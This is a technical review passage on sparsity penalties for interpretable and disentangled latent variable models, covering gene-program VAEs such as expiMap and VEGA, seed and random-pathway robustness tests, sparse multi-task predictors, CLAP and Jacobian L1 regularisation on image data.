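In the main demonstration, Lotfollahi and colleagues trained expiMap with Reactome programs on 32,484 healthy immune cells from four studies of blood and bone marrow. The query contained 13,576 blood cells from eight patients with lupus. Some had been treated for six hours with interferon-β, a signalling protein that triggers a strong antiviral response, and the rest were untreated. To map the query, the team froze all the trained model's weights except those that account for the new study's batch effects. A good map should place the untreated cells among healthy cells of the same type and keep the treated cells separate.

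To compare treated and untreated cells, they estimated for each program how likely a treated cell was to score higher than an untreated one, and kept programs where the odds were at least about 10 to 1 in either direction. Interferon pathways ranked highest and were active in every cell type. Some programs related to a family of cell-surface receptors responded only in myeloid cells, a group of immune cells that includes monocytes. These programs contain CXCL10 and related genes for proteins that attract other immune cells. Amino acid metabolism was active in one type of monocyte after treatment, which fits earlier findings about infection.

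expiMap also produced a better map than scVI, a VAE with a nonlinear decoder and no gene programs. Lotfollahi and colleagues measured how well the untreated query cells blended into the healthy atlas, and expiMap had an average batch correction score of 0.68, against 0.47 for scVI. scVI failed to mix untreated monocytes with healthy ones. The constraint therefore did not reduce accuracy in this experiment.

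They credit the interferon programs for this. When they removed the five programs that best separated treated from untreated cells and retrained the model, it wrongly mixed both kinds of cell with the reference. But under a hard mask, removing a program also removes one way for the model to change that program's genes. The failure shows that the model needs some latent with access to the interferon genes, but an unnamed latent with the same access might have worked as well. A version with shuffled gene lists would have tested the value of the names.

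In benchmarks on blood, heart, lung, colon and liver data, expiMap was competitive with scVI. It did better than a VAE with an unmasked linear decoder when training data were scarce. The constraint seems to help most with little data, as with the factVAE on walking data.

Another experiment comes closer to a test with a known answer. Lotfollahi and colleagues removed the interferon programs, the main B-cell programs and all B cells from the reference, then added four new latents for the query. One had the gene list for B-cell receptor signalling, and the other three had no list. The B-cell latent ended with 84 active genes, 66 from its list and 18 others, nine of which were known B-cell markers. Among the unlisted latents, one separated treated from untreated cells and another separated myeloid cells from the rest. The third stayed inactive for most of training and then began to pick up dendritic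 cells. The model thus recovered the two removed signals, though both were large.

Results on pancreatic cells were harder to interpret. The scores for two programs, the response to unfolded proteins and a form of protein glycosylation, had an absolute correlation of 0.93. Lotfollahi and colleagues suggest a biological link, which is plausible because both processes involve newly made proteins. But the two scores could also reflect the same change in the cells, and the model can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

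### VEGA's fixed lists

Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) built a VAE with a masked linear decoder in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*. VEGA has no group lasso, so it keeps every program the user supplies. Its mask is fixed, so training adjusts only the strength of the listed links between programs and genes. The decoder weights cannot be negative, which fixes the direction of each program's score but prevents a program from raising some of its genes while lowering others.

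A few extra latents connect to every gene and catch variation that no program explains. Seninge and colleagues recommend at most 16 of them, because more could capture signals that belong to the named latents. They also noticed that when gene lists overlap, the model may arbitrarily pick one of several equally informative lists and leave the others inactive, because the prior discourages correlated latents. To prevent this, they use dropout, which switches off random latents during training so that the model has to spread the information over all of them. expiMap's group lasso instead removes redundant programs. A short list of active programs is easier to read, but which programs remain may be arbitrary.

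On the same interferon data, VEGA also found the interferon pathway and a tryptophan-breakdown response specific to innate immune cells. The masked versions reconstructed the data slightly worse than a fully connected VAE. Seninge and colleagues acknowledge that fixed connections prevent the model from correcting a wrong gene list.

They checked how much the results depend on the training cells by leaving out the treated cells of one type at a time. Although the program names were fixed, on average only 72 per cent of the 50 programs that best distinguished treated from untreated cells stayed the same.

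### Retraining from new seeds

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and carries no information about biology, so a finding should hold when the seed changes. The most thorough tests of this use networks that predict a diagnosis or a treatment outcome. These networks share expiMap's central idea that each hidden unit stands for a gene or pathway and a database determines the connections, although they are not latent variable models.

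Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained one of the best-known examples, P-NET, with 50 new seeds. P-NET uses mutation data from 1,013 patients to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread, and gives each gene and pathway an importance score. Accuracy hardly changed between seeds. Many scores were similar to the published ones, but a substantial number were not, and in the two deepest layers the published network's top pathway fell to second place. DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was far less stable. The correlation between the scores of two retrained copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs had nearly opposite scores for the same data.

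Importance scores can agree between seeds even when the network has learned nothing real. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on randomly shuffled diagnoses, and its accuracy fell to chance. Yet the importance scores still agreed from seed to seed and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the true diagnoses. This happens because some pathways sit on many routes through the network and receive high scores regardless of the data. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* had reported the same two problems, poor reproducibility and bias from uneven connections, in networks trained on single cells.

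Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct the scores by averaging them over many seeds and subtracting the average scores obtained with shuffled diagnoses. After this correction, the androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, kept a high score, while TP53, a gene involved in many processes, dropped below zero. In a second dataset, which covered four kinds of cancer, correlations between the cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They interpret the lower correlations as greater specificity, though subtracting a noisy control would also lower them somewhat.

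A review of 25 biologically informed models, including expiMap, found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and only one whose developers had used shuffled labels. Lotfollahi and colleagues did run related checks on expiMap, varying the settings and the amount of data. They also found similar interferon results when they trained it on the query data alone.

### Replacing real gene sets with random ones

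If gene lists improve a model because they are biologically correct, random lists should make it worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (*Sparsity is All You Need*, 2025) tested this on 15 published models. They replaced the real links with random ones, kept the number of connections per unit the same, and ran each version 20 times. No model did significantly worse with random links, and three (PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG) did significantly better. The table shows results for these three and three others. AUC and the C-index both measure how often a model ranks two patients in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing. R² is the share of variance explained.

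| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PASNet | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| AutoSurv | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 |

The differences are tiny in both directions. The comparison even favoured the real pathways, because both versions used settings chosen for the real ones. For five models with manageable running times, Caranzano and colleagues repeated the test with 30 randomisations and got the same result. The accuracy of such a model is therefore no evidence that its gene lists are right. Sparse connections may still be useful by themselves, since they leave fewer weights to learn from a few hundred patients.

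The genes ranked as important also changed less than one might expect when the pathways were randomised. With real pathways, 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features had known links to tumours, and with random pathways, 20 did. For two other models, the importance rankings from real and random wiring had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. These comparisons concern the inputs and do not show whether the scores of real pathways are correct, because a pathway unit with random genes has no meaning to check. Caranzano and colleagues recommend comparing every new model of this kind with a randomised version.

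P-NET's developers, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), have since run that comparison on a new version of their network in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*. They also found similar accuracy with random connections, but the importance of pathway units varied less between runs when the pathways were real. They conclude that the real connections capture relevant biology. This is a fair response to a test of accuracy alone, but the results with shuffled diagnoses suggest another explanation. Real pathways differ greatly in how many connections they have, and these differences can produce stable scores without any biological signal. Glettig and colleagues observe that importance is spread more evenly in the random network. Repeating the comparison with shuffled diagnoses, or with random links that preserve each unit's number of connections, would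 help to separate the two explanations.

Their results for genes are less favourable. P-NET's lists of the 20 most important genes overlapped much less between runs than those from random forests or support vector machines, two older methods without pathway units. Sparse networks were more stable than dense ones, though.

*Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) compared a model of single-cell data with and without a database of which genes regulate which others. Accuracy was similar, but the model selected genes more consistently across runs when it used the database. Without it, different runs selected almost entirely different genes. Some of this gain may arise simply because runs that choose from fewer permitted combinations agree more often by chance.

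### What this means for program scores

None of these tests used expiMap or VEGA. The nearest case is AutoSurv, which is also built on a VAE, but its pathways shape the encoder and it predicts survival. Linear decoders with a single layer of programs may well be more stable than P-NET's six layers. But scores can be expected to change with the random seed when gene lists overlap and the choice of which programs to keep is arbitrary.

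The remedies carry over with some changes. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a review of these networks, lists dropout and restrictions on the weights as common ways to stabilise training, and VEGA has both. To average expiMap's scores over seeds, one would first have to give each program the same direction in every run. expiMap trains without labels, so there are no diagnoses to shuffle, but one could shuffle the genes between programs and keep the length of each list. If some random lists separated interferon-treated cells as well as the real interferon pathway does, a high score would be weak evidence about the pathway. That could easily happen, because interferon changes the expression of so many genes that a random list may contain several of them.

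Such checks remain rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, an October 2026 review, covers 59 studies of models trained on labelled data. In 25 of them, researchers tested whether the results made biological sense, usually by looking for known pathways, but only one study explicitly tested whether the explanations were stable or faithful to the model.

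## Prediction tasks as groups

In the models so far, the groups are parts of the data that a decoder reconstructs. Groups can also be prediction tasks. Suppose a hospital has X-rays labeled for several diseases. One encoder turns each X-ray into latents, and each disease has its own small predictor that takes the latents as input. If every predictor has a sparsity penalty, a latent adds a term to the total penalty for each task that uses it, much as a latent in the oi-VAE adds a term for each joint it moves.

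Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that sparse predictors can recover the true factors in this setting, assuming that each task depends on only a few factors and that different tasks depend on different ones. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies to learners that see only unlabeled data, and this method needs labels.

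### A shared encoder with sparse predictors

The method has two levels. The inner level takes the encoder f as given and fits a linear predictor W(t) for each task t by minimising

(1/n) Σ −log p(y; W(t)f(x)) + λ Σ_j ‖W(t)_j‖

The left-hand sum runs over the task's n examples. Column j contains the weights from latent j to the task's outputs. In a task with five classes, the column has five entries, and the group lasso removes the latent from all five classes or from none. In a task that predicts a single number, the column has one entry and the penalty is an ordinary lasso.

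The outer level adjusts the encoder to reduce the prediction loss that remains after the inner fits, averaged over all tasks. This outer loss has no penalty term, but the penalty still influences the encoder because the encoder's gradient includes how the latents affect the inner solutions.

A small example shows why this favours unmixed latents. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent with variance 1, and let a task's label be z₁ plus noise with variance 1. With λ = 0.1 and plenty of data, the predictor gives z₁ a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, which adds ½(0.1)² = 0.005 to the outer loss. If the latents are the blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the predictor has to use both, each with a weight of 0.71 without the penalty. The penalty shrinks both weights by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the outer loss. When the latents are uncorrelated, every weight that would be larger than λ without the penalty adds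 the same ½λ², so the increase depends on the number of these weights, not on their sizes. Lachapelle and colleagues also tried the penalty at the outer level, where it does depend on the weights' total size, and got very similar results.

Lachapelle and colleagues use batch normalisation to fix each latent's mean and variance, because rescaling the latents could otherwise make the penalty negligible, as in the oi-VAE. Without batch normalisation, the latents grew explosively during training and the predictors became less sparse.

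### How sparse predictors undo the mixing

The theorem concerns an idealised version of the method, with unlimited data and infinitely many tasks. A strict limit replaces the penalty, so each predictor may use no more latents than the true predictor uses factors. Let z be the m true factors of an input, ẑ the m learned latents, W a task's true weights and Ŵ its learned weights.

The proof begins by showing that the latents are a linear mixture of the factors. If the model predicts perfectly, Wz = Ŵẑ for every task and every input. Stacking the equations for m tasks with linearly independent weights gives an invertible matrix of true weights, so z = Lẑ for some matrix L. This L is invertible as long as the factors vary in all m directions. Substituting z = Lẑ back into the first equation gives Ŵ = WL. Any invertible L fits equally well, so varied tasks alone determine the latents only up to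 a linear map.

Sparsity then restricts L. Column j of Ŵ is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the matching entry in column j of L. If latent j contributes to several factors, every task that uses any of them also uses latent j, unless the terms cancel. Since L is invertible, one can pair each factor with a different latent that contributes to it. That latent appears in every task that uses the factor, so the learned predictors have at least as many links as the true ones. The sparsity limit allows no more links, so each latent must appear in exactly the same tasks as its factor. The latent paired with factor j can then contribute to another factor i only if every task that uses i also uses j.

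The theorem excludes this by requiring that, for any two factors i and j, some task uses i without j. L can then have only one nonzero entry in each column, so each latent is a rescaled copy of one factor. This holds even if the factors are correlated and the image doesn't determine everything about the scene.

### Which tasks have to occur

Suppose that the factors are an object's colour, size and orientation:

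| Factors that the tasks use | What the sparsest predictors determine |
|---|---|
| Colour and size; colour and orientation; size and orientation | All three factors |
| Colour and size; orientation alone | Orientation, but colour and size may be mixed |
| Colour and size; colour and orientation | Colour, but the size and orientation latents may both contain some colour |

In the top row, for any two factors, some task depends on the first but not the second. No task there depends on only one factor, so this condition is weaker than requiring an anchor for each factor.

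In the middle row, colour and size always occur together, so their latents have equal support and can mix without adding links.

The bottom row shows a factor that every task needs. Suppose that factor is colour, and one task has weights of 0.8 on colour and 0.3 on size. If the size latent is really size plus colour, the weights become 0.5 on colour and 0.3 on the mixture, so the task still uses two latents. The nested gene programs had the same problem. A factor like walking speed would therefore get a clean latent of its own but could leak into all the others.

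The weights must also vary between tasks that use the same factors. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three tasks, whose labels are z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. These tasks meet the condition on pairs of factors. But suppose the latents are a, b and c, with

z₁ = 3a − b − c, z₂ = −a + b + 3c, z₃ = a + 3b + c

The three labels are then 2a + 2c, 4a + 2b and 4b + 4c. Each task uses two latents, just as it would with the true factors, even though every factor is a mixture of all three latents. Such cancellations have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, but a real collection has a finite number of tasks with fixed weights.

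The condition on pairs is easier to meet. If each of six factors enters each task independently with probability ½, the chance that 30 tasks violate the condition is at most about 0.5 per cent, according to Lachapelle and colleagues' bound. Real tasks are less varied than this. For example, related diseases tend to involve the same signs.

### Shapes with correlated factors

To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The images vary in six known factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. For each task, the researchers included each factor with probability ½, drew normally distributed weights for the included factors, and used their weighted sum plus noise as the label. Each task had only 50 images, but they kept generating new tasks during training.

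They compared the lasso with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights instead. These are the MCC values they report for four of the trained models, with the best λ where a penalty was used:

| Penalty on the predictors | Correlation between factors | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ridge | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Lasso | 0.9 | 0.96 |

All the methods recovered the factors up to a linear map unless λ was very large. The lasso's advantage therefore comes from undoing the linear mixing, as in the theorem. This is cleaner evidence for a sparsity penalty than the oi-VAE's comparisons on real data, because the encoder and the tasks were the same with and without the penalty.

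Joshi and colleagues showed that MCC can be misleading when factors are strongly correlated, so the ridge model's MCC of 0.79 may be due more to the correlation than to any unmixing. DCI scores confirmed that the lasso was more robust to correlation than ridge followed by independent component analysis (ICA), which finds statistically independent directions in the latents. Ridge with ICA deteriorated sharply as the correlation increased, because the factors were no longer independent, as ICA assumes.

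The good results depend on choosing λ well, and Lachapelle and colleagues did not study how to choose it without knowing the true factors. They point out that accuracy on held-out data does not show which value is best.

They also broke the condition on pairs by dividing the six factors into fixed blocks, so that each task used all the factors in one block and no others. With blocks of two, MCC stayed reasonably high, though equal blends of the two factors would score 0.71. When every task used all six factors, the lasso did poorly and fell below ridge. The lasso did not need exact zeros in the true weights, however. It recovered the factors almost as well as before when those weights came from a Laplace distribution, which produces many small weights but no zeros.

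### Sparsity and accuracy

Disentangled latents can make sparse predictors more accurate. Lachapelle and colleagues showed this in a simulated regression where only five of 100 features mattered. With 25 training examples, a lasso on the true features explained more than half of the variance in new data. A lasso on a random rotation of the features explained almost none, as did ridge regression on either version. The lasso needed 50 examples to reach its best result with the true features and 150 with the rotated ones. The advantage of the true features shrank as more of them mattered, and all the methods performed similarly with enough data. The simulation supplied the true features, so it did not test whether a model can learn them.

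The test on real images used *mini*ImageNet, a standard benchmark for few-shot classification. Each task has five classes with five training images each. The encoder produces about 16,000 features. The classifier for each task is a support vector machine with a group lasso penalty, which treats each feature's weights for the five classes as one group. Training adjusts the encoder so that classifiers fitted to the 25 images work well on other images from the same task.

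On new tasks, the sparse version was about as accurate as the dense one at around 30 per cent sparsity, and its accuracy fell as sparsity increased further. Different tasks reused many of the same features, but Lachapelle and colleagues did not examine what those features represent. The benchmark has no known factors to compare the features with, and the theorem does not directly cover this version of the method.

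### Penalising prediction and reconstruction together

A sparse predictor can still be hard to interpret if nobody can tell what its latents mean. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, address this with CLAP, a VAE that also predicts labels. A doctor can change one latent at a time, see how the decoded image changes, and name the latent. This is useful only if the latents that predict a disease also affect the image.

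CLAP divides its latents into core latents, which a linear classifier uses to predict the labels, and style latents, which only help to reconstruct the image. It penalises each core latent i by

λ‖(B_i, C_i)‖

where B_i contains the latent's weights in the first step of the decoder and C_i its weights in the classifier. Since C_i covers all the labels, this is a whole-latent penalty, not a separate term for each task. It therefore favours one latent that serves both purposes over a separate latent for each, although it does not forbid a latent that only predicts.

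A second VAE, rather than the penalty, separates the factors. It shares the decoder, but its encoder also receives the labels. It assumes that the core factors are independent given the labels and that their variances change with the labels. Suppose two factors both have variance 1 in healthy patients, and variances of 4 and 2 in sick ones. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated in healthy patients but have a covariance of 1 in sick ones, which the model does not allow. If both variances rose to 4, these mixtures would be uncorrelated in both groups, and the labels could not separate the factors.

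Taeb and colleagues prove that with unlimited, noise-free data, CLAP recovers the core factors and predicts as well as possible. The penalty in their theorem counts latents instead of summing lengths. This removes surplus latents, so the user does not need to know the number of factors in advance. In the experiments, CLAP had ten core latents, though the labels depended on only two or three factors.

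On three synthetic image sets (MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB), CLAP predicted artificial labels with an accuracy above 0.99. When Taeb and colleagues varied its predictive latents, each changed one factor, such as size or colour. In tests on MPI3D they also removed parts of the method:

- Without the sparsity penalty, some latents served for prediction and others for the picture.
- With only the predictive VAE, single latents changed several factors at once.
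- With one label instead of four, CLAP separated the factors less well.

Taeb and colleagues judged these results by looking at pictures. They report no MCC or DCI, although the true factors were known, and they chose the penalty strength by looking at similar pictures from the training set. The method did work on MPI3D, even though the labels there violate the independence assumption. For example, every image with one combination of labels shows a cone, and the small cones are all red or blue while the large ones are white, brown or olive.

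On real chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP had an accuracy of 0.903, against 0.898 for CCVAE, an earlier VAE that also predicts labels. The interpretability constraints did not make CLAP less accurate than CCVAE, but there is no accuracy figure for CLAP without the penalty. If most of the diseases are rare, always answering "no" would also give high accuracy. One of CLAP's latents changed the shape of the heart and another the shape of the lungs, whereas in CCVAE the two changed together. The lung latent had more weight in predicting lung infiltration than in predicting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), which Taeb and colleagues consider medically sensible.

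### Later work on task predictors

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that when a shared encoder has fewer latents than the number of dimensions the labels effectively depend on, the best encoder is generally a nonlinear function of the factors. A sparse linear predictor cannot undo this distortion. In their simulations, the labels depended on eight dimensions. Nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones with fewer than eight latents, and both fitted almost perfectly with eight or more. Using very few latents to make the weights easier to read can therefore undermine the linear step of Lachapelle and colleagues' proof.

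A linear mixture can also be undone without sparse predictors. Zhou and Klindt show that, when the factors are non-negative and there are as many latents as factors, it is enough to require non-negative latents and prefer small ones. This worked in their simulations but converged slowly. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) study factors that are categories, such as an object's type, in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*. Their encoder outputs blocks of units, with exactly one unit active in each block. They prove that if the blocks match the true categories and the network solves enough varied linear tasks perfectly, the encoder's output equals the true categories up to relabelling. This holds even if every task uses every factor. In practice, however, the network does not always solve the tasks perfectly. With five factors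 of five categories each and 30 tasks, it did so in three of five runs.

Other work changes how the penalty treats factors that many tasks need. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) adds a term that encourages tasks to share latents. The resulting models were more robust to changes in the data, but when the sharing term was too strong, the latents clustered and no longer separated the factors. *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (2026) splits each task's weights into a part common to all tasks and a deviation for that task, with a stronger sparsity penalty on the deviations. A variable that every task needs then incurs a smaller penalty if it is included once in the common part, whereas a pairwise penalty would count it again for every task.

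*Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (2026) goes further and assumes that all tasks depend on the same few inputs. That assumption is reasonable for selecting measured variables, which already have fixed meanings, but for latents it would remove the differences between tasks that Lachapelle and colleagues rely on.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) want to recover only the factors that all tasks share. A reward model learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers, and it may learn to reward irrelevant features such as length. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues treat each human rater as a task that depends on a few latent factors. If one rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. Their theorem recovers the shared factors as a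 set, so these may be mixed with one another but not with the remaining factors. This agrees with the colour example above, where the factor that every task used was the only one recovered separately from the others.

The shared factors are the ones that should count only if every rater responds to all the genuine aspects of quality and no irrelevant feature influences every rater. If every rater prefers longer answers, the method cannot distinguish length from quality. Ng and colleagues tested the easier case in which the irrelevant feature, or a stand-in for it, is known in advance, but they did not test this version.

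## Images without given groups

Unlike joints, genes and diseases, pixels do not keep the same meaning from one example to the next, so a penalty on fixed links between latents and pixels would have no clear meaning. Researchers therefore penalise how much an image changes when a latent changes, and measure this separately for each image.

### The Jacobian

Let g be the decoder, which turns a code z into the brightness of every pixel. Its Jacobian at z is the table of slopes

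J_ij(z) = ∂g_i(z)/∂z_j

with one row per pixel and one column per latent. Displayed as an image, column j shows which pixels get brighter and which get darker when latent j increases slightly. If the decoder is linear, so that g(z) = Wz, the Jacobian is the matrix W for every z. In a nonlinear decoder it changes with z.

Suppose a strip of six pixels contains one bright dot, and a latent gives the dot's position. As the dot moves from pixel 2 towards pixel 3, pixel 2 darkens and pixel 3 brightens, so the latent's column of the Jacobian is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Near the right-hand end, the column is (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1). The latent changes only two pixels at a time, but over its full range it changes all six. A fixed table of links would therefore have to connect it to every pixel, as if it controlled the brightness of the whole strip. Averaging the Jacobians over many images would cause the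 same problem.

Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, penalise the sum of the absolute slopes at each code:

γ Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij(z)|

This penalty resembles a pairwise one in which every pixel is its own group, but it acts on the decoder's overall response to a latent rather than on any single layer's weights. The difference matters because, as Rhodes and Lee point out, the product of sparse weight matrices need not be sparse, while a network with dense weights can have a sparse Jacobian if its nonlinear units switch off. The oi-VAE avoids the problem by giving each group its own decoder, but in an ordinary image decoder all the pixels share the same layers.

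A VAE already implicitly penalizes the squared slopes of its decoder. The encoder adds noise to each latent, the decoder carries it into the image, and steeper slopes make the resulting error larger. This is why VAE latents tend to line up with principal directions. But a squared penalty does not favor one direction over another when the image changes equally strongly along both.

Suppose a longer strip has two dots, far apart, each with its own latent. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees leaves the sum of the squared slopes unchanged but raises the sum of the absolute slopes by 41 per cent, as in the earlier example where reaching and waving each moved one joint. The L1 penalty therefore favours one latent per dot, whereas the VAE loss alone is the same either way.

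### Dots, robots and natural scenes

Rhodes and Lee added this penalty to the β-VAE and called the result the JL1-VAE. They trained it, with ten latents in the main experiments, on three kinds of image:

- Natural scenes in greyscale, cropped to 16 × 16 pixels, with no known factors.
- Three black dots at random positions on a white background. The factors are the dots' six coordinates.
- Four photographs of a real robot arm tiled in a 2 × 2 grid, which they call MPI3D-Multi. In each tile the arm holds a blue block in a different place.

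They chose the dots partly because all three affect the image equally strongly, a case that a β-VAE cannot resolve. The columns of the JL1-VAE's Jacobian separated the motions of individual dots, while the β-VAE's did not. The JL1-VAE also separated the four robots better. On natural scenes, its latents changed small patches of the image, while the β-VAE's had more widespread effects.

These comparisons were by eye, but Rhodes and Lee also scored the models on the dots. They used modularity, which is high if each latent carries information about only one factor, and the mutual information gap (MIG), which is high if one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does. Because the penalty acts locally, they made local versions of both scores. They picked a random setting of the factors, sampled 10,000 images with every factor within a distance ρ of it, and computed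 the score on those images. They then averaged the results over 20 such settings.

When ρ was a tenth of each factor's range, the JL1-VAE scored significantly higher than the β-VAE on both measures (p < 0.001, ten training runs each). It also beat five other VAEs designed for disentanglement. Penalizing squared rather than absolute slopes brought no improvement over the β-VAE, as the two-dot strip would suggest. When ρ was the full range, the JL1-VAE and the β-VAE had indistinguishable scores. Rhodes and Lee conclude that the JL1-VAE's penalty disentangles locally but not globally, since a latent could follow one dot in some images and another dot in others.

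The dots were a poor test of global disentanglement, though, because they look identical and nothing in an image shows which one is labeled first. Over the whole dataset, any latent has the same statistical relationship to each dot's position, so no encoder could reach perfect modularity.

*Mechanistic Independence* addresses the same difficulty in pictures of two balls that differ only in position and colour. Before scoring, its procedure relabels the balls in each image to match the encoder's convention. With this relabelling, a model that sums the outputs of two separate decoders, one for each ball, scores 99.6 per cent. The model has no Jacobian penalty, so its score is not evidence for the JL1-VAE, but it shows that a low global score can result from the labels.

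Rhodes and Lee set γ high enough that reconstruction began to suffer, to make sure the penalty was having an effect, and found that much larger values could make the model collapse. They estimate the Jacobian by nudging each latent in turn and running the decoder again, so the penalty takes more computation as the number of latents grows. Training on the larger images took about 2.5 hours instead of 45 minutes.

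They do not expect the penalty to help with factors that change the whole image, such as lighting. They also do not expect it to help much with pictures of a single robot arm, where the main factors all move the same object within the same patch.

### Sparse dependence against sparse latents

In a later and broader test, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026, *Diverse Dictionary Learning*) compared an L1 penalty on the Jacobian with an L1 penalty on the latents themselves, which favours a sparse code. They added each penalty to three existing models: FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's VAE with an extra term for independence; EncDiff, which generates images by removing noise step by step; and DisCo, which is based on a generative adversarial network. The images show simple shapes in a room (Shapes3D), cars from different angles (Cars3D) and a single robot arm (MPI3D). They trained every version with three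 random seeds.

Their two measures are DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score. To compute the FactorVAE score, one fixes a single factor across a batch of images, lets the others vary, and finds the latent that varies least. The score is how accurately that latent identifies the fixed factor.

| Model and images | FactorVAE score, original | With sparse latents | With sparse Jacobian | DCI, original | With sparse latents | With sparse Jacobian |
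|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE, Shapes3D | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.871 | 0.484 | 0.477 | 0.575 |
| FactorVAE, Cars3D | 0.708 | 0.501 | 0.752 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| FactorVAE, MPI3D | 0.599 | 0.440 | 0.639 | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
| EncDiff, Shapes3D | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| EncDiff, Cars3D | 0.779 | 0.729 | 0.756 | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.256 |
| EncDiff, MPI3D | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.676 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
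| DisCo, Shapes3D | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.712 |
| DisCo, Cars3D | 0.727 | 0.761 | 0.789 | 0.319 | 0.294 | 0.320 |
| DisCo, MPI3D | 0.396 | 0.308 | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.324 |

The sparse Jacobian beats sparse latents in 17 of the 18 comparisons and the original model in 16, and the exceptions are all EncDiff results. Most of the gains over the original model are small given only three seeds. On MPI3D, for example, FactorVAE's score rises from 0.599 to 0.639, with standard deviations of 0.064 and 0.084. The penalty may therefore help a little even on the single robot arm, but the evidence is weak.

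The most striking gap is in FactorVAE scores on Cars3D, where the runs with a sparse Jacobian average 0.752 and those with sparse latents average 0.501. The runs with sparse latents have a standard deviation of 0.434, however. Three runs that scored 0, 0.75 and 0.75 would produce almost exactly this mean and spread, so one failed run probably accounts for the gap, and the other two may have done as well as the runs with a sparse Jacobian. DCI on the same images is below 0.15 for all three versions, so none of them separates the factors well by that measure.

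Zheng and colleagues assess image quality using example pictures instead of a score. They consider EncDiff's images still realistic with the penalty, and show that swapping one latent between two images can transfer a single property, such as the colour of a wall. These examples do not rule out a moderate loss of quality, like the loss in reconstruction that Rhodes and Lee saw.

They also tried two other penalties on FactorVAE. One, from *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021), makes the Jacobian's columns perpendicular without making them sparse. The other, the Hessian Penalty, discourages one latent from changing the effect of another. On Cars3D and MPI3D, both did worse than FactorVAE with no added penalty. This suggests that the benefit comes from sparsity and that other restrictions on the Jacobian are not enough. However, on synthetic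 data with three factors, the Hessian Penalty and the sparse Jacobian both had an MCC of 0.826.

The synthetic data give clearer evidence that the penalty itself matters. With three to five factors, raising its weight from zero to 0.05 increased MCC from about 0.7 to between 0.81 and 0.84. Equal blends of two factors would give an MCC of about 0.7. When every output depended on every factor, MCC was only 0.38 to 0.55.

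### Recovering sets of factors

Even a perfectly sparse solution need not isolate every factor. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the learned decoder has no more dependences than the true one, then for any two collections of pixels, the latents that affect both do not mix with those that affect only one, and the latents exclusive to one do not mix with those exclusive to the other. Factors that affect exactly the same pixels can still mix. Every factor can be recovered only if the patterns of dependence differ enough to set each one apart. These patterns need not be sparse, and recovery is possible even when nearly every pixel depends on nearly every factor.

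The theorem assumes that the decoder is sufficiently nonlinear and that the learned latents do not cancel a real dependence everywhere. The second assumption excludes the leaning and twisting example, where using one latent for each shoulder removes two of the four true links. Zheng and colleagues consider this assumption mild, but it rules out the case in which a preference for fewer links selects the wrong latents.

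Moving objects are another difficulty. In the theorem, a pixel depends on a factor if the factor can change it in at least one image. If three dots can move anywhere, each can affect every pixel, so their dependency patterns are identical and the theorem cannot separate them. The training penalty can separate them because it acts on each image's own Jacobian.

*Mechanistic Independence* handles moving objects by counting nonzero slopes separately at each setting of the factors. Its central condition is a sparsity gap between blocks of factors, where a block might be all the factors of one object. There is a gap if every set of latents that mixes factors from different blocks has more nonzero slopes than the sparsest set that keeps the blocks apart. The theorem also requires that no block can be split into smaller blocks with a gap between them, and that the learned latents have a gap between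 their blocks. Each learned block then matches one true block up to an invertible transformation, which can mix the factors within that block in any way.

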